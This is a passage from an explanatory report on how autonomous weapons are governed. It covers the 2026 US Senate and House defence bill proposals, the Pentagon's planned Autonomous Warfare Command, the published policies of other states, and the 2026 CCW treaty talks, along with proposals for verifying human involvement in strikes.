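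In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. He was particularly worried about countries that host American bases, where an enemy might trick a hastily fielded American weapon into killing local people so that the host government would close a base or its airspace. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group developing such weapons had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

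### The Senate committee's text

The directive is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of it into law through the annual defence act. The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the proposal in detail.

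It also went further than the directive. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a means to intervene or terminate, have fail-safes that enable manual control, and give their controllers adequate monitoring data. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

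The text quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) forbids lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which is much weaker than the ban on autonomous weapons that the headline suggests. A weapon that selects its own targets could meet that condition, as it can under the directive. The committee wrote a categorical ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, so it could have banned autonomous munitions just as plainly. Liang reports that the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

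The committee's Republican majority accepted the proposals, which mostly follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The proposals also draw on Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which defines "ultimate human responsibility" as an ability that a human has. A person can have the ability to stop a strike without watching at the moment it needs to be stopped.

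The Senate committee sent *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) to the full Senate on 15 June. The House committee's version was less specific and would require the Pentagon to update its own directive, taking many of the same issues into account. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, though the House version would leave it much more of that power.

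There is no sign that the Senate's rules had become law by early December 2026. The same Senate bill would authorise a new drone command, and a Pentagon memo from 30 November still allowed for the possibility that Congress would not legislate for one. Even if Congress passes a defence act soon, negotiators could drop the Senate's rules on autonomy or replace them with the House's.

### Could a munition without a radio link comply?

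The Senate's demands are easiest to meet when the operator has a link to the weapon. The table shows how far a munition without such a link could meet them.

| Demand | What the munition could offer | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervision | A person could watch the area through another drone | The person could see a mistake coming but not prevent it |
| Intervention or termination | The munition could end its search at a time or boundary set before launch | Nobody could respond to a child walking up to the target |
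| Manual control in an emergency | Nothing after launch | The whole function |
| Monitoring data | The crew could check the munition before launch | Any information about what its sensors detect in flight |
| Records of target selection | The army could keep a copy of the software and settings | What the munition detected just before it struck, unless a recorder survived |
| Reports to the repository | The crew could report a wrongful strike if a patrol or another drone found it | Strikes nobody found, and almost every near miss |

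The most serious gap in the repository may be missing reports of near misses. A munition might start to dive on a school bus, stop identifying it as a target and resume searching. If the crew had a video link, they would see this and could report the fault before it killed anyone. Otherwise, they would know only that the munition later destroyed a truck, and would probably record the mission as a success.

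Taken literally, the requirement for manual control would rule out any munition that nobody can contact after launch, including one that attacks only radars. The directive is more permissive because it lets a weapon end an attack on its own instead of consulting an operator. The committee may not have intended such a large change, given its enthusiasm for autonomous weapons elsewhere in the bill.

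The law's effect would depend largely on whether it applied to a weapon's design or to each use of it. If only the design counted, the Pentagon could buy munitions with a good link and launch them where it expected jamming to cut the link within minutes. The munitions would comply with the law even though nobody could stop them once the link was cut. If the law applied to each use, a commander who expected heavy jamming would have to keep the munition on the ground, use a weapon piloted through a fibre-optic cable, or find another way to attack. That rule would protect civilians better, but it would also prevent armies from using autonomous weapons in the conditions where they most want them.

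### A new command and a smaller testing office

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the US military's scattered drone programmes (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands, such as US Central Command, direct forces from several services.

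The new command is still being set up. The November memo, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operational capability. The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and to choose a commander by 7 January. Creating a combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

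The command's mission is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons quickly and to win "the cost exchange" by making the enemy spend more than the United States does. That mission will give it strong reasons to field weapons early, yet a Senate staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the committee's bill would also give the command some authority over testing.

The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang. The Senate committee wants that office to make sure autonomous weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy. If both proposals went through, the office would have more to test and far less money. The command could do some tests itself, and its crews might find practical faults sooner than a distant office would, but its officers would be judging weapons that their own careers depend on delivering.

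The administration has also tried to stop suppliers from setting limits. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions". The June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system on which American forces depend. This makes military sense, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon during a battle. But it would also prevent a company that discovers a dangerous fault from suspending its software without the government's approval.

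### Published policy in other countries

**Britain** comes closest to the American approach. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so Britain, like the United States, does not always require a person to approve each strike. Rules from 2024 also make named senior officers responsible for how each part of the defence ministry uses AI.

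Britain has sometimes required more human control than its weapons needed to function. The original Brimstone missile could search an area for armoured vehicles and choose one by itself. For operations in Afghanistan, the Royal Air Force added laser guidance so that aircrew could pick the exact target, because its rules of engagement required a person in the loop. But those rules applied to a particular campaign, and a government can change them for the next war without changing its published policy.

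**China** has explained its position mainly in diplomatic papers, which are not orders to its forces. A 2018 paper described the weapons of concern narrowly. Among other criteria, they had to be impossible to stop once started, so a munition with an abort button would fall outside the description even if its software chose every target. China has published no detailed equivalent of the American directive, and little is known about how its forces approve such weapons.

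**Russia** told other governments in 2022 that its defence ministry had adopted a policy on AI in weapons, and it accepts in general terms that people should keep control of such weapons. The Zaporizhzhia strike is hard to reconcile with any strong version of that principle, because nobody could have called off a drone without a radio link. It might fit a weaker version that counts choosing the fuel station beforehand as control.

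**Ukraine** has stated its limits mostly through officials and commanders. Officially, it does not field autonomous weapons, but its former defence minister has described tests of them in occupied Crimea. The American directive similarly distinguishes testing from fielding, although a test over occupied territory can kill people just as an ordinary mission can.

**Israel** has not published a comparable directive, despite its long history of making loitering munitions. When journalists reported in 2024 on Lavender, a system that proposes people as targets, the Israeli armed forces replied that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own orders, which are secret. Their reply did not cover what a commander may let a munition select after launch.

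### Which rules can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check compliance with some rules by examining the weapon. Anyone who captures or buys an intact munition can test whether its abort function works, and even wreckage may show whether it had a radio receiver, as wreckage did in Zaporizhzhia. A time limit is harder to check because it is only a software setting. Examining the weapon cannot show whether a commander thought carefully before launching it.

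Congress can check more than the public can. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the weapon, explain why it needs the waiver and state how long the waiver should last. Until the end of 2029, a separate law also requires annual reports to the committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which must now cover legal reviews too. But the committees still depend on the Pentagon to describe its weapons accurately and to recognise when one needs a review or a waiver.

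The public cannot tell how often the Pentagon uses its senior review. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through it. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop (2026) still found the Pentagon "largely unforthcoming" last June. Few weapons may have needed the review, or officials may have approved many in secret. The Pentagon could settle this by publishing how many weapons it has reviewed, approved and rejected each year, and how many waivers it has granted. These figures would reveal nothing useful to an enemy.

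## Why is there no treaty on autonomous weapons, and what would one require?

A government can rewrite its own rules on autonomous weapons, and outsiders often cannot check whether it follows them. A treaty would hold several armies to the same limits and would be harder to abandon. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but its members can act only when none of them objects, and the United States and Russia object to binding rules. In November 2026 the members agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding.

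### One objection is enough

The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980 with 128 parties. Most of its rules are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines or blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The parties decide by consensus, so one state's formal objection can stop a protocol that the other 127 want. The most recent protocol dates from 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

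The consensus rule affects what states write as well as whether they agree. The CCW's expert group spent three years drafting "elements" of an instrument on autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026, the last day of its final session, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. The group adopted its report by consensus that day, according to a transcript published by the United Nations (2026). But the ICRC pointed out that the group had only reaffirmed general principles of existing law and had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict. *No agreement to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), from the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that the text left out a ban on unpredictable weapons despite broad support for one.

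A state can also use the rule to delay proceedings. On 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but it did reach a decision on autonomous weapons.

Many governments tolerate this because the CCW includes all the major military powers, as In den Bosch stressed in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* when he chaired the expert group. If a protocol were adopted there, the states most able to build the weapons would at least not have blocked it, although each could still decline to join.

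### Two more years of drafting

The Review Conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Under the final document, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes it, the experts must write an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its legal nature, and recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The instrument must set out what the laws of war require for autonomous weapons and how states should meet those requirements. The experts will first meet on 1 March 2027 and report in 2028.

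The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some countries refused to accept the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Agreeing to negotiate a protocol would have committed them to aim for binding rules, but they can elaborate voluntary guidelines instead.

The decision combined parts of several proposals:

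| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | 2028 | 10 a year |

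The Swiss government called the result a significant step forward, while the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are partly right. The experts previously had only to list elements of an instrument, and now they have to write the instrument itself. But they have 20 days of meetings to do so, fewer than any of the three proposals would have allowed. Their recommendation on the instrument's legal force also requires consensus, so the states that refused to negotiate a protocol in 2026 can block a recommendation for one in 2028.

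### What governments want

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements by negotiating instead of repeating the same discussions. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also called for urgent work on a binding instrument.

The United States says nobody has shown a need for new legal restrictions. It prefers a non-binding document because states could revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argues, as it did in 2018, that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians.

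**Russia** holds that existing law covers these weapons. According to the legal news service JURIST, Russia also cited an earlier paper of its own, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Russia accepts the CCW as the place for discussion, and its veto there lets it block a result it dislikes.

Several European governments have supported rules without insisting on a treaty. In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other lethal autonomous weapons. They left open what legal form the rules would take. Some have since taken a firmer position. In October 2026 Norway called for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions and regulations, according to Løvold.

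**China** divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which it would ban, and acceptable ones. It defines the unacceptable ones so narrowly that it can favour a ban in principle with little effect on its own forces. It abstained when the General Assembly's First Committee voted on the subject in October.

The ICRC is neither a state nor a party to the CCW, but governments listen to it on the laws of war. In August the ICRC (2026) urged states to start negotiating a protocol at the Review Conference, because the dangers would be far harder to contain once armies had widely deployed the weapons. Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline and told states to reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol. Their tactics differ somewhat. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) accepted the experts' text as fulfilling their mandate, though a binding instrument would need more. Human Rights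 Watch (2026) likewise urged states to adopt the text, as written or strengthened, to avoid losing 12 years of work.

### What 163 votes and 98 states measure

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee, in which every UN member can vote on disarmament, adopted a resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" but did not specify that the instrument should be binding, so a government that wants voluntary guidelines could vote for the resolution. The CCW has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states that voted in favour are not among them. The vote is good evidence that most governments want the talks to produce something, but weaker evidence that they want a treaty, and it does not bind the CCW.

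The figure of 98 comes closer to measuring support for a treaty. It comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count the coalition made halfway through the Review Conference. JURIST describes these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, a looser standard than the title suggests. The count may also include states that are not parties to the CCW, as an earlier one did. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties. Even if all 98 are parties, they make up 77% of the membership, and CCW decisions require every party's consent.

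These states could negotiate outside the CCW, in a forum where a majority is enough. Governments frustrated with the CCW did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Each treaty has more than 100 members, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could be stricter, but it probably would not bind several of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

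### Ban some, restrict the rest

Most treaty proposals take a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict how armies may use the others.

The UN and the ICRC want the first tier to cover weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and weapons that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The experts' September text already lists some measures for the second tier, which covers other weapons. Armies should use these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, suitably limit the types of target and the operation's duration, area and scale, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias. The ICRC would make this tier stricter by allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, keeping the weapons away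 from civilians, and requiring effective supervision.

States that support a two-tier text can still disagree about what the first tier should prohibit. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles from the United States, Britain, Japan, Poland and six other countries, with prohibitions based on existing law. A ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians would fit that approach, but attacking civilians is already a crime. A ban on weapons that target people would go further, because enemy soldiers are normally lawful targets. A state can therefore support a two-tier text that prohibits nothing new.

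### Two loitering munitions and a boat

In its 2024 exercise, SIPRI asked experts how a two-tier system should treat two imaginary loitering munitions, one for attacking vehicles and one for attacking people. Their answers give treaty drafters some idea of which distinctions would be easy to make.

Few people would put every anti-vehicle munition in the prohibited tier. A weapon that attacks only tanks, for ten minutes over an empty desert, fits easily into the second tier. But the experts disagreed about the software update that made the weapon more accurate and less predictable. A treaty that banned "unpredictable" weapons without defining the term would not settle that disagreement, and each government could decide that its own weapons were predictable enough.

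Drafters could reduce the problem by requiring a test result instead of a general assurance. For example, an army might have to show under which conditions the munition misidentifies more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, and not launch it in those conditions. If the army could not identify them, it would be barred from using the weapon. States would still have to agree on the maximum error rate, but their disagreement would be explicit.

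The experts found the anti-personnel munition an easier case, and all of them rejected the version that judged armed civilians by their posture. They doubted that sensors could support such a judgement, and better technology might overcome those doubts. But part of the ICRC's case is an objection to letting machines kill people on the basis of data at all, which better technology would not answer.

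The two objections lead to different treaties. A munition might recognise enemy uniforms and rifles almost perfectly and be used over a stretch of front line that civilians left months ago. A treaty that only restated existing law might allow it, provided it could also recognise a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC's proposal would ban it however well it worked. The stricter rule can be defended on grounds other than dignity, because surrendering soldiers often still wear their uniforms and may not have had time to put down their rifles. With a simple ban, investigators would also not have to argue about how reliably the software recognises raised hands.

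An explosive boat that searches for warships would fall into the second tier under either approach. A treaty could limit it to a few hours in an area away from shipping lanes and require it to become harmless afterwards, much as the 1907 Hague rules require of drifting mines. A ban on weapons that target people would not normally cover the boat, even though a frigate may have 200 people aboard, because the ship, not its crew, matches the target profile.

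A treaty that classified attacks only by what triggers the weapon would leave a loophole for attacks on small boats. If a navy programmed an explosive uncrewed boat to attack inflatable dinghies, the treaty would treat this as an attack on an object, because the sensors detect a dinghy. But the only reason to attack a dinghy is the people in it, who may be commandos, fishermen or migrants. A list of permitted targets, such as warships above a certain size, would close the loophole.

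### "Existing law is enough"

The American and Russian objection is partly right. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every autonomous weapon, and a two-hour unsupervised search over a busy town road is almost certainly unlawful today. An army that ignores those rules may ignore a new protocol too.

Governments disagree about what the existing rules require, including whether an attack begins at launch or at impact, how specific a target must be, and whether someone must be able to call the weapon off. One commander could therefore send out munitions with no communications link and believe this was lawful, while another believed it was forbidden. A treaty could settle such questions by setting a maximum search time or requiring a working link when the weapons operate near civilians.

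States have added a specific ban to general law before. In 1995 they adopted a CCW protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026. This precedent offers only limited support for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because few armies badly wanted blinding lasers, while jamming has made autonomous guidance valuable to both sides in Ukraine.

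The American alternative, a non-binding document, would be quicker to revise and could help armies that have no policy. A protocol could offer some of the same flexibility by keeping its main limits short and putting test methods in an annex. The main weakness of a voluntary document is that it is least useful on the most disputed questions. If Russia thinks it is allowed to use munitions that nobody can recall, it can ignore the relevant paragraph without breaking any promise.

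### "Nobody can define the weapon"

In a 2024 submission, the United States argued that disagreement about the nature of these weapons had led to different views about what the talks should produce. A ban on weapons that nobody can stop would cover very little, but one on every weapon that selects a target by sensor might include missiles in service for decades.

The experts have since come closer to a definition. Their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The September text keeps this approach and excludes cases where the people who plan or carry out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing. Even the United States and Russia allowed that wording.

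States could still disagree about what "specific target" means. Russia could argue that the fuel station in Zaporizhzhia was the specific target and that the drone's operators controlled the timing by choosing when to launch, so the drone was not an autonomous weapon. Ukraine could reply that the operators had left the exact aiming point to software. The September text does not obviously resolve that case.

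States also disagree on what to call the role people should play. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Australia, Brazil, Germany, Britain and others supported "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, and Russia complained that the phrase was subjective and had no general relation to international law. "Context-appropriate" is vague, but so is "excessive" in the rule of proportionality, which armies have applied for decades.

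A treaty could make the definition of an autonomous weapon matter less by applying some of the same limits to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If a time limit also covered munitions that lock on after launch, a government would gain little by relabelling a searching munition as semi-autonomous. But the treaty would then affect more existing weapons, so fewer states might join.

### "Our rivals will cheat"

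Breaking Defense (2023) reported that American officials have worried that a treaty would hold back useful military technology in the countries that complied with it. A country that gives up autonomous munitions might find its piloted ones jammed while the enemy's autonomous ones keep hitting their targets. Countries near Russia take this kind of risk seriously. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to withdraw from the treaty against anti-personnel mines, which Russia had never joined.

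The strength of the objection depends on what an army would have to give up. A two-tier treaty would let it keep piloted weapons, terminal guidance towards a target that an operator has marked, and autonomous attacks on objects such as radars in places without civilians. Giving up unpredictable weapons would be a small loss, since commanders already have reason to avoid a munition that might attack a friendly column. A ban on autonomous attacks on people would be a greater sacrifice, because infantry are among the most common targets in Ukraine. So would a requirement to keep a communications link where the enemy jams it.

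States could also let a party suspend some of the rules if its enemy broke them. That would make joining less risky, but the rules might then fail in the war where civilians needed them most, after each side had accused the other of breaking them first. Those accusations would be hard to settle because it is difficult to prove that a weapon chose its own target.

### Checking whether a person was involved

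A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, because inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a munition needs an operator's approval to attack. The same aircraft, camera and computer may work either way, depending on a setting, and an army could load different software after an inspection. Armies would also resist letting foreigners read their targeting software, because that could help an enemy learn how to fool it.

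Supporters of a treaty can point out that the blinding-laser protocol has no inspectors either, and that most of the laws of war depend on investigating violations afterwards. But rules without inspection have failed badly before. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

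Checking strikes is a more promising approach than checking weapons. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies record what the operator saw and ordered in each attack. Soon after the attack, the army would send an international body a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code calculated from the file. The body could not reconstruct the record from the hash. If someone later alleged that a munition had chosen a bus by itself, the army would hand over the record, and inspectors would recalculate the hash. If anyone had altered even one frame of the video, the hashes would not match.

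Auditors could also check a sample of the records. Suppose an army made 10,000 strikes, 1% of them without the human decision the treaty required, and recorded them all honestly. Auditors who checked 300 records at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>).

A dishonest army would try to fake its records or leave some out. The hash shows only that nobody has changed a file since the army registered it, so an army could register a fake recording within minutes of the strike. Leaving out a strike is riskier if the treaty requires a record of every one, because investigators who trace a wreck to that army could treat the missing record as a violation in itself. They would still have to establish who launched the weapon, and the army could claim that jamming had cut the video. Governments at war are unlikely to let outsiders audit their strikes,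 though some might accept an audit after the fighting ends.

Some limits would be easier to check because they depend on hardware, so inspectors would not have to read any code. A munition with ten minutes of fuel or battery power cannot search for longer than that, whatever software it runs, and anyone who captures one intact can measure how long it flies. A treaty could therefore limit the endurance of munitions that have no receiver for an operator's commands. This would not reveal who chose the target, and an army could fit a receiver that nobody used. But it would give an unsupervised weapon less time to come across the wrong vehicle.
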